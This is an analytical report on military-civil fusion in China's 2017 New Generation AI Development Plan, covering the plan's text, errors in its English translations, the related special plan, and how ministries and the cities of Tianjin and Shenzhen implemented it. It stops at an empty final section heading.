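# Military-civil fusion in China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

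## What are the 2017 AI plan and military-civil fusion?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the AI plan) is China's national programme for AI research, industry and use up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 20 July 2017 under the title *新一代人工智能发展规划* (document no. 35 of 2017, dated 8 July). One of its six main tasks is military-civil fusion (军民融合), the policy of having the military and civilian sectors share technology, people, facilities and standards. The policy is older and much broader than the AI plan. It covers logistics, education and mobilisation for war, and by the time the plan appeared it had its own commission, headed by Xi Jinping, the Communist Party leader.

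### What kind of document the plan is

A State Council plan is an instruction within the government. In a short notice at the start of the AI plan, the State Council tells provincial governments, ministries and other bodies under it to carry out the plan conscientiously. The plan is not a statute, since the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass China's laws, and it contains no penalty for companies that ignore it. Part V calls for new laws on liability and privacy and new safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots.

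The plan also does not set a budget. Part IV directs officials to use existing funds and facilities, draw in company and private capital, and leave the market the leading role in allocating resources. The plan's many yuan figures are targets for the size of an industry, not sums the government promises to spend.

Under Part VI of the plan, an existing leading group on reform of the science and technology system coordinates the work, a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology manages it day to day, and a new advisory committee studies long-range questions. Officials are to divide up the tasks, assign each a responsible unit and a timetable, and review progress every year and at mid-term. No military body appears in this chain of command. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gained a voice later, when a major general from the military's science and technology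 committee joined the advisory committee in November 2017, according to Lorand Laskai's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* (China Brief, 2018).

*Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the standard English version of the plan, introduces it as an "aspirational document". That description fits the plan's targets better than it fits Part VI, which describes ordinary administration.

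### Tasks and targets

The six parts run from diagnosis to delivery: the strategic situation, the overall requirements (principles and targets), the main tasks, the allocation of resources, supporting measures such as law and standards, and the organisation of the work. Part III, on the tasks, is much the longest. The six tasks are:

1. an open and coordinated research system, covering basic theory, shared technologies, research platforms and the training and recruitment of specialists;
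2. an "intelligent economy", meaning new AI products such as robots and self-driving vehicles, and the use of AI in factories, farming, logistics and finance;
3. an "intelligent society", with AI in schools, hospitals, courts, city management and policing;
4. military-civil fusion in AI;
5. infrastructure, above all fast networks, data and supercomputers;
6. a new national AI research project, with links to the AI work already under way in other state programmes.

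The plan sets targets in three steps, each with a goal for the level of Chinese technology and two figures for the size of the industry.

| By | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
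| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world overall; China is a main global centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

To meet the plan's targets, the core AI industry would have to grow more than sixfold between 2020 and 2030. The State Council defined neither "core" nor "related" industries in the plan, which leaves much room for interpretation in judging whether China has hit a target. The plan lists defence as one of several fields of use, alongside manufacturing and medicine in the 2025 step and social governance in the 2030 step, but sets no separate figure for it.

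### From combining the sectors to fusing them

Chinese leaders had been trying to join the military and civilian economies for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. The earlier policy was called 军民结合 (*junmin jiehe*), "combining the military and the civilian". *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology* (Stone, 2021), a guide for the US Air Force's China institute, traces the phrase to the 1950s and places its height in the 1980s, under Deng Xiaoping.

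Under Deng, skills and industrial capacity moved mainly from the defence sector to civilian industry. Mao's policies had left the civilian economy in ruins, and Deng wanted the arms factories to help rebuild it. In 1978 he told the defence industries to give at least half their capacity to civilian goods, and during the 1980s they built 475 production lines to make them. Some of these defence firms became household names, such as the television maker Changhong.

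The newer term replaces *jiehe* ("combination") with *ronghe* ("fusion"). Audrey Fritz, in CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, dates its first authoritative use as a guiding principle to the report that Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, gave to the Party Congress in 2007. By her count, the term first appeared in a national Five-Year Plan in the one for 2011–2015, which used it four times, and the next plan used it ten times. Chinese strategists often explain the change by comparing combination to bolting parts together and fusion to a chemical reaction. The comparison is vague, but the policy's scope did change. The older term mostly covered the defence industry and its products. According to Stone, theorists of fusion include the country's whole system of research and education, its social services and emergency management, and new fields such as space, cyberspace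 and AI.

The direction of fusion also changed, towards bringing civilian technology, talent and capital into defence. Moving defence assets into the civilian economy was already routine, according to Lafferty's chapter for the US National Defense University, *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*. The reverse was not, and China had few institutions for it. In October 2017, the PLA Air Force's logistics department signed an agreement with JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, that showed what the leadership wanted. The two ran supply drills with delivery drones in rural Shaanxi and Yunnan, and Laskai wrote that state media hailed the partnership as a model of fusion.

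English readers can easily miss the shift. Elsa Kania pointed out in The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (2019) that official translations often render both Chinese terms as "civil-military integration". One example is China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017), an English text of a speech Xi gave a month before the AI plan came out. The English phrase is also the general term for defence and commercial industries drawing on the same assets in any country, including the United States.

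Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in March 2015, and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, ratified the decision a year later. (Laskai dates Xi's move to 2014, but Lafferty and Kania both give 2015.) Beijing Review (2015) reported that Xi, speaking to the PLA's delegates at the March 2015 legislative session, called the work preliminary and complained of poor coordination at the top and lax implementation. According to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024), the slogan has since become rarer in major policy documents, and listed companies have grown wary of it.

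### A defence industry behind a wall

Xi was trying to fix a split economy. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief by Kania and Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a defence sector of slow state-owned conglomerates, cut off from a commercial economy that was moving much faster. Several things kept the two apart. The conglomerates had state-sanctioned monopolies to protect. The PLA was used to buying from them, and in some cases corruption seems to have encouraged senior officers to keep doing so even when a private firm had something better. Private firms that wanted military work faced licensing and secrecy rules, and they could often earn more elsewhere.

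The separation between the civilian and military sectors mattered less while the most advanced technology came out of military laboratories. Lafferty cites an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, which argued that this was the pattern in the twentieth century but that disruptive technology now usually starts on the civilian side. If that is right, an army that buys only from the old defence industry will tend to get new technology late. It will also pay twice, because civilian and military institutes win separate grants for much the same research. Advocates of fusion regularly claim that over 80 per cent of the technologies in leading armies' equipment also have civilian uses, but since they are arguing for the policy, the figure is best taken as a rough indication.

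The other worry was money, because weapons were becoming more expensive while China's growth slowed. Party leaders believed that ruinous military spending had helped bring down the Soviet Union. Sharing civilian and military resources offered a way to strengthen the army without a Soviet-sized defence budget. The leaders' model was largely American. In 2015 Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called for a military-industrial complex like America's, according to the South China Morning Post's 2017 article *Chinese president takes on new role to spearhead civilian-military tech transfer*.

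### The Central Commission

Before 2017, nobody was in charge of military-civil fusion. The highest government office devoted solely to the policy was a department inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it could not give orders to the more senior agencies that ran the laboratories and factories. Lafferty describes a 2010 guideline that divided responsibility for the policy in weapons research and production among at least 20 institutions. A coordinating group of officials from 23 military and civilian departments followed in 2012. It met every year, but its members all held the same rank, so none could settle a dispute.

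On 22 January 2017 the Politburo created a commission with more authority. Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) described it as the central agency for decisions, deliberation and coordination on major questions of fusion, reporting to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. Xi chaired the Central Commission. Three other Standing Committee members, including Premier Li Keqiang, became vice-chairmen, and two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission also had seats. Zhang Gaoli, one of the three Standing Committee members serving as vice-chairmen, ran the commission's office, a job normally held by someone more junior. The commission first met in June 2017, a month before the AI plan was released.

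The Central Commission is a Party body, while the AI plan is a government document whose Part VI does not mention the commission. Still, the commission brought together the people who could give orders to ministries and the armed forces. Lafferty thought this was a credible way to address the problems at the top but was more doubtful about the levels below. The same large and scattered set of institutions still had to do the work, and local officials and companies had their own interests, which more pressure from Beijing would not remove.

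### Why AI looked like a good candidate

In 2017, much of China's strength in AI lay in commercial firms separated from the military, the kind of divide that military-civil fusion was meant to overcome. In the AI plan, the State Council claimed that China led the world in speech recognition and visual recognition. Kania, writing in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* in June 2017, drew attention to the data behind such systems. A program learns to recognise a voice or a face from very large numbers of examples, which internet companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had. It was uncertain how far this advantage would carry over to military use, because shoppers' photographs and spoken searches are very different from radar signals and drone footage.

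In spring 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania found that PLA strategists held workshops on the match because they thought the program's play resembled a commander's planning. The military's Joint Staff Department called for the use of AI in command and decision-making. At a conference on military-civil fusion and AI in June 2017, Zhou Ji, the head of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told AI specialists, industry leaders and officers that no dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) would matter more than AI over the next ten years.

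Some small efforts had already begun. In late 2016, a research institute for intelligent equipment opened in Beijing with PLA support to work on robotics, unmanned systems and what its founders called military brain science. But Kania judged that the PLA was still at the stage of speculation and early experiment. The State Council also conceded in the plan that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, which limited the civilian technology that fusion could give the PLA.

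## What does the AI plan say about military-civil fusion, and how was it translated?

Military-civil fusion is the shortest of the AI plan's six tasks, at five sentences and about 250 Chinese characters. It has none of the sub-headings or boxes of technical priorities found in most of the others. Two more passages on fusion and several mentions of defence appear elsewhere in the plan. Most foreign readers know these passages only in English, and the English versions translate them poorly.

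### The five sentences

Put into plain English, China's State Council gives officials these instructions in Part III, task 4:

1. Carry out the national strategy of military-civil fusion in depth, and promote a pattern of fusion in AI that takes in every factor of production, covers many fields and brings high returns.
2. Plan research on the basic theory and key shared technologies of AI with joint military and civilian use as the aim, and set up regular channels through which research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry can talk and coordinate.
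3. Promote the two-way transfer of AI technology, strengthen AI's support for command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment, and guide AI results from the defence field into civilian use.
4. Encourage capable civilian-sector researchers to join major AI projects in defence, and promote the quick embedding of all kinds of AI technology in defence innovation.
5. Strengthen a common system of technical standards for military and civilian AI, and advance the joint planning and open sharing of research platforms and bases.

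The opening sentence ties AI to the national strategy but does not describe any transfer between the military and civilian sectors. Its stock phrases also appear in Part II of the plan, where they describe fusion in general.

The instruction on research has the widest reach of the five. "Basic theory" and "key shared technologies" are also the titles of two boxes in the plan's first task, which list eight fields of theory and eight technologies, ranging from machine learning and brain-inspired computing to chips, unmanned systems and language processing. An official who took the wording literally would therefore plan the core of China's AI research for military and civilian users together, before anyone knew how the results could be used. Both sides would draw on the same knowledge, rather than one transferring it to the other. The "defence industry" (军工单位) in the same sentence of the plan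 means arms makers and their institutes, not troops.

The sentence on two-way transfer gives each direction one clause after the general phrase. AI would go into command, wargaming and equipment, and defence results would go to civilian users. The next sentence covers only transfer into defence, first of people, by inviting civilian researchers to work on defence projects, and then of technology "of all kinds".

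The last sentence is also about sharing, in this case standards and research facilities. If the military and civilian sectors use the same standards, a component or data format from one should work in the other. Joint planning of laboratories and test sites would deal with the old problem of paying twice for the same research.

### How two-way is "two-way"?

The five sentences contain eleven clauses. Three point towards defence: support for command decisions, wargaming and equipment; the involvement of civilian researchers; and the quick embedding of AI in defence. One points towards civilian use. Four cover what the two sectors are to share, namely research, channels of communication, standards and facilities. The remaining three are the phrase "two-way transfer" and the two general aims at the start.

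The phrase accurately describes the exchange the State Council wants, though it wants more technology to go from civilian to military use than the reverse. The State Council names three military uses for AI and no civilian use for defence technology. This fits the shift that military-civil fusion had already made by 2017 towards using civilian technology in the armed forces.

Counting clauses is a crude measure, and this count depends on some interpretation. Only the clause on researchers specifies a civilian starting point. The clauses on command decisions and on embedding specify a destination but no origin, so an algorithm from a military laboratory would satisfy both. A civilian origin is still the natural reading, since the State Council wrote the plan for civilian officials and devoted most of it to civilian AI. The reverse clause is explicit that the source is the defence field and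 the destination is civilian use.

### Fusion and defence in the rest of the plan

Part II lists four basic principles and places fusion under "open source and open" (开源开放). The paragraph on this principle starts with open-source sharing among companies, universities, researchers and users. It then calls for the two-way transfer of military and civilian research results and for the two sectors to build and share resources for innovation. It ends with China's part in global AI research and governance. The State Council evidently saw fusion as another kind of sharing. A foreign university considering a joint project might see it differently, because the same paragraph encourages both international cooperation and cooperation with the military.

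The firmest wording is in the first task, in an item on research platforms. There are five of these:

- open-source software and hardware
- collective intelligence, meaning large groups of people working together online
- systems that combine human and machine intelligence
- unmanned systems
- public data and safety testing

The State Council writes that all of them "are to" (要) advance military and civilian sharing, in line with the requirements of deep fusion and "relevant regulations". It does not name the regulations, so any force the clause has must come from other documents.

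Defence also appears in the plan's general aims. The "guiding ideology" at the start of Part II makes the deep fusion of AI with the economy, society and national defence the "main line" of the whole effort. Here "fusion" refers to combining AI with the fields that use it, not combining the military and civilian sectors, although the Chinese word is the same. Later, Part II calls for using AI to raise China's defence strength, and the fifth task calls for digital infrastructure that meets the needs of defence, the economy and society.

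Two of the plan's three dated steps, those for 2025 and 2030, list defence among AI's fields of use. The 2020 step does not mention it. These passages make it hard to call defence an afterthought, but they state only a general aim.

### What the State Council left out

Task 4 contains no budget, numerical target or deadline, and it names no military body. The plan as a whole never mentions the PLA or the Central Military Commission, and cites only the Party leadership and the State Council as the authorities behind it. Other documents on fusion do name the military. The special plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology, which came out a month later and ran to 2020, opens by citing the Central Military Commission as well as the Party leadership and the State Council, in the translation by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

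The five sentences mention companies once, as one of four groups that are to keep in regular contact. They do not require companies to take military contracts, hand over data or report discoveries. The clause on platforms comes closest to imposing a duty. It might apply to some companies, because the plan elsewhere supports leading firms that build open-source platforms, but it sets a requirement for platforms without specifying what their owners must do.

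The verbs are mild as well. Four of the eleven clauses use a form of "promote" and two use "strengthen". The more definite verbs, "deploy" (部署, for planning research) and "set up", describe work that officials do themselves. The language is softer towards everyone else, with officials told to "encourage" civilian researchers and "guide" defence results into civilian use. The State Council treats companies similarly throughout the plan, so the mild verbs don't indicate special caution about the military. It is sterner in Part V, where it tells officials to step up punishment for data abuse and privacy violations.

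### The English translations

Creemers and colleagues published their translation through DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy, on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the plan came out. They asked readers to send corrections. In October 2018, Graham Webster, one of the four translators, changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in the title but did not change the rest of the translation.

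A second English version, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), is by Flora Sapio, a scholar at the foundation, with a research assistant and an intern. The two versions contain errors in many of the same places.

| Chinese | Meaning | Creemers and colleagues | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
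| 以军民共享共用为导向 | with joint military and civilian use as the aim | missing | missing |
| 军工单位 | defence-industry organisations | "military industry units" | "military units" |
| 军事推演 | wargaming and simulation | "military deduction" | "military deduction" |
| 优势民口科研力量 | capable civilian-sector researchers | "people's scientific research forces" | "folk scientific research" |
| 国防领域人工智能 | AI in the defence field | "AI", in "the domain of national defense" | "national defense intelligence" |
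| 通用标准 | common standards | "common" missing | "common" missing |
| 要 (on platforms) | are to | missing | "shall" |

The most serious fault in the translation by Creemers and colleagues is that it omits the instruction to aim basic research at joint military and civilian use. In its place is a sentence about building AI "based on" research into common theory and technology, which makes little sense and does not mention the military. Anyone relying on it would conclude that fusion starts once a technology exists, whereas in the Chinese it starts with the choice of what to research. A provisional translation by the Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds industrial research, includes the instruction in full, so the omission is not the result of a change in the original.

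The translation by Creemers and colleagues omits the word "common" from the clause on standards, which causes a similar but smaller problem. The Chinese describes one system that serves both sectors, but "military and civilian AI technology standard systems" could equally mean two separate systems, the arrangement that fusion was supposed to end.

"People's scientific research forces" errs in the other direction by suggesting a uniformed body, perhaps one connected to the People's Liberation Army. The Chinese 民口 means the civilian side, which includes state universities and institutes as well as private firms, and 力量 ("forces") is an ordinary word for people and capacity. The translators also mistook 优势, here an adjective meaning "strong", for a verb, and wrote that officials are to "encourage and advantage" these forces. "Folk scientific research" is no better, since it sounds like the work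 of amateurs.

"Military deduction" means little in English, even if it isn't exactly wrong. Kania (2017) kept the phrase in *Battlefield Singularity* but explained in a note that it seems to cover planning, analysis, wargaming and simulation in support of strategy and campaigns. She pointed out that a Chinese term for wargaming contains the same word, *tuiyan*. Kania was one of the four DigiChina translators, so her note is the closest thing to a correction of the phrase. NEDO chose "military exercises", which loses the element of analysis. Translating the phrase as "wargaming" makes the clause clear. The State Council wanted AI used in the kind of planning that PLA strategists had thought of when they watched AlphaGo.

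The foundation also made mistakes of its own, which tend to make the plan more alarming. "Military units" suggests that universities and companies coordinate with troops, and "national defense intelligence" makes AI projects look like spying. In Part II, where the State Council wants to use AI to raise China's defence strength, the foundation's translators wrote of enhancing "the national defense strength of artificial intelligence". They kept the firmer verb in the clause on platforms, but they used "we shall" so often elsewhere in the plan that a reader has no reason to notice it there.

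The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either is accurate. Both use "military deduction", omit the same clause about joint use, and translate a phrase about combined sensing in the fifth task as "integration awareness". Two teams working separately would be very unlikely to end up with all three. One version may have drawn on the other, or both may have started from the same machine translation.

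A third appearance of the English text is not an independent check on the translation either. In 2021 the US Air University republished the plan in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a series of translated Chinese documents, and thanked DigiChina for making it available. The web page uses "New Generation" in its headline but still uses "Next Generation" in its introduction.

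Some of the translation choices affect only style. It hardly matters whether the body of the plan says "new" or "next". Creemers and colleagues use "two-way conversion" and "two-way transformation" in different places for two-way transfer, and "national defense construction" is a stiff rendering of a phrase that means building up the country's defences. The errors that change the meaning have no consistent slant. Some make the plan sound more military than it is, while the worst obscures how early in the research process the State Council wanted fusion to begin.

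### "Fusion" or "integration"?

Creemers and colleagues translate the policy's name in three ways, as "civil-military integration" in the open-source principle, "military-civil integration" in the clause on platforms and "military-civilian integration" in the fourth task. All three mean the same thing, but a search for one will miss the passages that use the others. None contains "fusion", the word most American writers now use for the policy. By November 2017 Kania was using "military-civil fusion" in her own work.

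There is a fair case for translating 融合 (*ronghe*) as "integration". Official Chinese translators often do so, and the word is common in Chinese policy writing. In the AI plan alone, the State Council also applies *ronghe* to academic disciplines, to virtual and physical environments, and to blockchain and AI. Translators usually call these "integration" or "convergence". If they use "fusion" only for the military case, they make an ordinary word look special and rather menacing.

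Translating 军民融合 as "fusion" distinguishes the policy from its predecessor, 军民结合. In CSET's translation of the special plan, one sentence describes how China built its weapons research system on "military-civil integration" (军民结合) in the years up to 2015, and the next reports the beginnings of a system of "military-civil fusion" (军民融合). If both terms were translated as "integration", readers would miss the change of policy. That seems reason enough to prefer "fusion", as long as readers don't take it to imply a closer merger than the Chinese term does.

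CSET uses the term "military-civil fusion" in different translations but doesn't always explain it the same way. Its introduction to the special plan defines the term as a "two-way flow" in which the military and civilian sectors exchange technology and other resources, with each direction reinforcing the other. Its summary of the city of Tianjin's 2018 plan for fusion in "intelligent technologies" describes it as building a "US-style defense industrial structure", in which private companies supply the armed forces and find commercial uses for military technology. A footnote to that summary gives the purpose as economic development and military modernisation that strengthen each other.

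Both definitions describe a two-way exchange, but they differ on who takes part. The definition in the Tianjin summary centres on private companies, and the same summary translates 民口单位, "civilian-sector organisations", as "private companies". Applied to the AI plan, this definition would leave out most of the participants the State Council had in mind, which include research institutes, universities and the defence industry as well as companies. Much of what the State Council wants them to share is basic research, standards and laboratories, which are not bought or sold under defence contracts. The broader definition, a flow of technology and other resources, fits the five sentences much better.

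## Which measures were meant to move technology between the two sectors?

In the AI plan, the State Council asked officials to promote two-way technology transfer between the military and civilian sectors but included almost no measures for doing so. The measures are in the special plan, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission issued in August 2017. The special plan has 16 numbered tasks and covers all fields of science and technology. Military and civilian science officials were jointly responsible for carrying it out, whereas the AI plan lists no military body among those in charge.

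### The faults the drafters admitted

The plan first cites crewed spaceflight, the BeiDou navigation satellites, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and a quantum communications satellite as successes. All are large state projects. None is an example of the army buying a better product from a private company, which was harder to arrange.

The document then lists many faults. Nobody had designed the system from the top, and the departments involved did not coordinate. Military and civilian research plans did not connect, and neither did the arrangements for sharing facilities. Technology transfer had unclear criteria for judging it, weak incentives, and channels that, in CSET's translation, "are not smooth". A set of policies for fusion in science and technology did not yet exist.

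The complaint about criteria matters a good deal to the people who would have to do the work. A researcher whose employer judges staff by how many papers they publish gains nothing from spending a year adapting software for the navy. The drafters therefore wanted technology transfer to count towards job titles, posts and appraisals, and wanted inventors to receive a fair share of the proceeds.

### From a civilian laboratory to a military user

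Suppose a university laboratory wants to build a program that counts ships in satellite photographs for a port authority, and a naval unit could use a similar program to spot vessels in drone footage. This example is invented, but the measures it illustrates come from the special plan.

Fusion would begin before a technology was developed. Under the Central Commission's guidance, military and civilian officials were to assess major research projects together. A new group of "key special projects" would fund dual-use work in ten fields, from electronics and remote sensing to farming and public safety, and military needs would help set the direction. In the example, an officer on the panel might ask the laboratory to make its program work on infrared images as well as daylight photographs, which would be easier to do at the start than after the program was finished.

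The laboratory might also apply to a new fund for basic research. The fund was to support mainly basic research for defence and help turn civilian basic research to military use, so it was less even-handed than the phrase "two-way transfer" suggests. Its size was not specified. Presumably, work on recognising objects from very few examples would qualify, but a small improvement to ship-counting software would not.

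One proposed measure was a set of rules for sharing equipment between the state's key laboratories and their defence counterparts, and between military test facilities and large civilian ones. Lists of what was open to sharing would be published. Access would not necessarily be cheap, since the owners of defence-industry facilities were mostly to negotiate terms with outside users on market principles.

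The armed forces were also to adopt civilian standards where these were good enough, and suitable military standards were to become civilian ones. For an image program, these standards cover details such as file formats and how a camera records its position. If a drone and a satellite use different formats, somebody has to rewrite the software before the navy can try it.

The naval unit may never have heard of the program. To address this problem, the special plan called for a national public platform that would publish research results from both sectors and offer evaluation and search services, together with trading centres to handle sales and finance. The government was also compiling a simpler list, the *Recommended Catalogue of Civilian Technologies and Products for Military Use*. In a notice on the catalogue, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the defence-industry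 regulator (2018) asked local officials to collect products from civilian companies, institutes and universities. The fields included target recognition, image processing and unmanned equipment. Each locality could put forward up to about 40 entries in a field, and no entry could contain state secrets.

The imaginary ship counter would fit well in this catalogue, but the catalogue only shows the armed forces what civilians have to offer. The laboratory still would not know what the navy wanted, and being listed would not mean that an order was close.

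If the navy wants to use a civilian laboratory's program, the two sides have to agree on who owns what. The special plan called for better accounting for the cost of intellectual property in military research and purchasing, which would presumably let the laboratory include a licence fee in its price. It also called for a system to downgrade and declassify defence research, which matters for transfer from the military to civilians. For example, if naval engineers improved the program until it could find a small boat in rough seas, rescue services would want the new version but could not have it while it remained secret. The plan did not specify who would decide what to declassify, or on what grounds.

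The special plan gives little detail on the last step, the sale to the military. If the researchers form a company, they face the licensing and secrecy rules that had long kept private firms out of defence work. Under the plan's one clause on this problem, officials are to adjust and improve market entry, the matching of suppliers with military needs, and the publication of information. The plan is more specific about tax relief for research spending and high-technology firms. One reason for the difference may be that the two bodies that issued the plan manage research and do not control most military purchasing.

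The plan also proposed supporting measures, including a sub-fund for military and civilian results within an existing national fund for commercialising research, and new institutes that would work for both sectors. It encouraged cooperation with well-known foreign institutions, including research centres abroad and joint centres with countries strong in the relevant technology. A foreign university approached by one of these institutes would have good reason to ask about its military work.

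Few of these measures had criteria for judging success. By 2020, the national platform and "a batch" of trading centres were to exist, and transfer efficiency was to multiply from an unstated baseline. Reviews were planned for the mid-term and the end.

### A fusion plan that never mentions AI

The term "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) does not appear in the Chinese text of the special plan, and the AI plan is not among the six documents the special plan lists as its basis. Its closest references to AI are "intelligent unmanned" technology (智能无人), the first of eight frontier fields, and "brain science and brain-inspired research", one of the large projects it proposes preparing with 2030 in view.

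The omission may be because the State Council had released the AI plan only a month earlier. The special plan's wording does not exclude AI, and the ship counter could qualify under electronics or remote sensing. But although the two documents overlap, someone else had to connect them, and the special plan was not the official instructions for carrying out the AI plan's passage on fusion.

The office set up to implement the AI plan may have been one such measure. USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a report on the Ministry of Science and Technology's kick-off meeting of 15 November 2017, states that fifteen ministries and departments were involved. It does not name them, so it is unclear whether any military body was included. The major general's appointment to the advisory committee that month does not settle this, because the committee was a separate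 body. According to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, the committee had 27 members, most of them with academic and research backgrounds, and was meant to advise on plans and projects.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's first choices for national AI platforms were plainly civilian. At the kick-off meeting, it assigned self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent. CFR's *Beijing's AI Strategy* interprets the AI plan's implementation office as an attempt by the ministry to win back control of high technology from rival ministries and academies. That seems plausible, and it suggests a simpler link between the AI plan and the special plan than any list of members. The ministry ran the AI plan's office and had also co-issued the special plan.

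### Universities and industry

Two other ministries wrote their own plans to implement the AI plan, and they treated fusion very differently.

In April 2018, the Ministry of Education published its plan for universities, which CSET translated as the *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. Support for military-civil fusion is one of the plan's four basic principles. It is also a separate task, which includes joint military-civil innovation bases and more joint research projects. The ministry singled out unmanned systems and systems that combine people and machines. It wanted universities' innovations to be "upgraded for military use and downgraded for civilian use", which implies that the military would get the better version. The plan also lists national defence, alongside medicine, farming and the courts, among the fields to which universities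 should transfer their AI research.

The ministry set no numerical targets for joint bases or projects, or for how much military research universities should do. It did set targets for teaching. By 2020, universities were to have 100 degree programmes combining AI with another subject, 50 textbooks, 50 online courses and 50 AI schools or research centres.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's three-year plan of December 2017 does not mention military-civil fusion, the armed forces or defence. Its image-recognition target was for video systems to detect over 97 per cent of faces in complex moving scenes by 2020 and identify over 90 per cent correctly. The ministry named security and finance as the main uses. It also set targets for drones, but these concern steady cameras, obstacle avoidance and keeping out of restricted airspace.

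In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry supports research on "group engagements" by drones, which English readers might take to mean combat. The Chinese is 群体作业, "group operations", an ordinary term that would cover several drones spraying a field.

This ministry did take part in fusion. A few months later, it was collecting entries for the catalogue of civilian products for the military, through a department whose name still used the older term, 军民结合. The ministry evidently handled military work in separate documents, so the three-year plan's silence on fusion is weak evidence of whether a face-recognition system might end up in military use.

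### How Tianjin joined the two plans

The government of Tianjin, a northern port city with the rank of a province, issued an overall plan for "intelligent technology" (智能科技) and ten action plans as a single document, no. 112 of 2017, covering 2018 to 2020. One of the action plans, which CSET dates to 2018, is about military-civil fusion and cites both the national AI plan and the national special plan as its basis.

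Local officials also borrowed from both the special plan and the AI plan. The special plan describes fusion in science and technology as the meeting point of three national strategies. The Tianjin plan opens with almost the same sentence, but about fusion in intelligent technology. The Tianjin plan's general aim, a pattern of AI fusion covering every factor of production and many fields, comes from the AI plan. So local officials took the special plan's measures to apply to AI, even though that plan did not mention AI.

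The Tianjin plan's projects are more concrete than anything in the national documents. The city would work with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on drones and an operating system for "swarm intelligence" (群体智能). CSET's summary omits "swarm" and calls this an "intelligent operating system". Researchers would use machine learning to study brain signals and build thought-controlled wheelchairs, driverless vehicles and an automatic sniper rifle. Engineers would design a supercomputer processor with at least 256 cores for scientific computing and deep learning. A testing centre for networked sensors, based on work at the National University of Defense Technology, would support elderly care and smart buildings as well as the army.

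Other projects, including isotope separation, fibre lasers and the welding of rocket fuel tanks, have little to do with AI. The plan covers all six of China's defence industries, and Tianjin already had a rocket factory, a helicopter company and a maker of military-linked computer chips. Officials seem to have listed the defence projects they had, or hoped to attract, under a heading that Beijing favoured.

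The most interesting proposal, from Tianjin, deals with market entry, the special plan's weakest point. The city wanted a platform to act as a "through train" for civilian suppliers, guided by the two bodies that had issued the special plan. The platform would publish major projects and research needs from across the armed forces. Local companies could apply there for research and production work and for the qualifications they needed to do it. The makers of the imaginary ship counter could then go to one place for both. Tianjin could not deliver this alone, because it had no authority to publish the military's needs or grant the qualifications.

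The platform was to be complete by 2020, by which time transfer in both directions was to have begun, and "deep" fusion was to follow by 2025. The few numerical targets included 40 improved manufacturing processes for rockets by 2020 and "dozens" of "assassin's mace" products (杀手锏). Tianjin's plan for civilian AI research also uses this phrase, where it means something closer to a winning product than the secret weapon it suggests.

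The fusion plan lists several sources of funding but gives no amount for matching support for projects that won national funds, corporate bonds, the sale of securities backed by defence-industry assets, or the Haihe Industry Fund. CSET's description of the plan as silent on funding is therefore slightly too strong. Tianjin had started the Haihe fund with 20 billion yuan and hoped to attract another 500 billion from outside investors, but that money was for advanced manufacturing in general. The often-quoted target of 100 billion yuan by 2020 is for the size of Tianjin's whole intelligent technology industry and does not specify a share for fusion.

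The incentive in Tianjin's fusion plan was that departments' work on fusion would count in their performance appraisals. This gave officials a reason to report progress whether or not any technology had moved. The city's plan for recruiting specialists was more precise about money, offering up to 10 million yuan in research funds to a Nobel laureate or scientist of similar standing who spends at least six months a year in Tianjin.

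### Shenzhen's later incentives

The special plan expired in 2020. Its slogan has since become rarer in major policy documents, but some of the work has continued. In 2025, Shenzhen's defence-industry office (深圳市国防科工办, 2025) invited companies to apply for rewards for putting defence-industry technology to wider use, under rules that date from 2017. The stated aim is to make the city's capacity for innovation serve the building of national defence, a plainer phrase than "fusion". One city's wording is weak evidence of what Beijing now prefers, but the scheme is an example of how the incentives work.

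The office pays only after a product has sold. To reach the top class, a product of advanced international standard needs sales of at least 50 million yuan and a profit margin of 10 per cent. A product that leads only within China needs 100 million yuan in sales and the same margin. A company can also qualify by replacing a technology that foreign governments have embargoed, if this serves national strategy and helps related industries develop.

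In an undated notice, the same office offered up to 30 million yuan per project to teams that take on set technical problems in AI and other fields. It pays as the work passes agreed milestones, and it bars bidders with direct ties to the organisation that set the problem. In 2017, the special plan had listed weak incentives as a problem but gave no figure for any reward.

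## How have Western analysts read the plan, and does the evidence bear them out?

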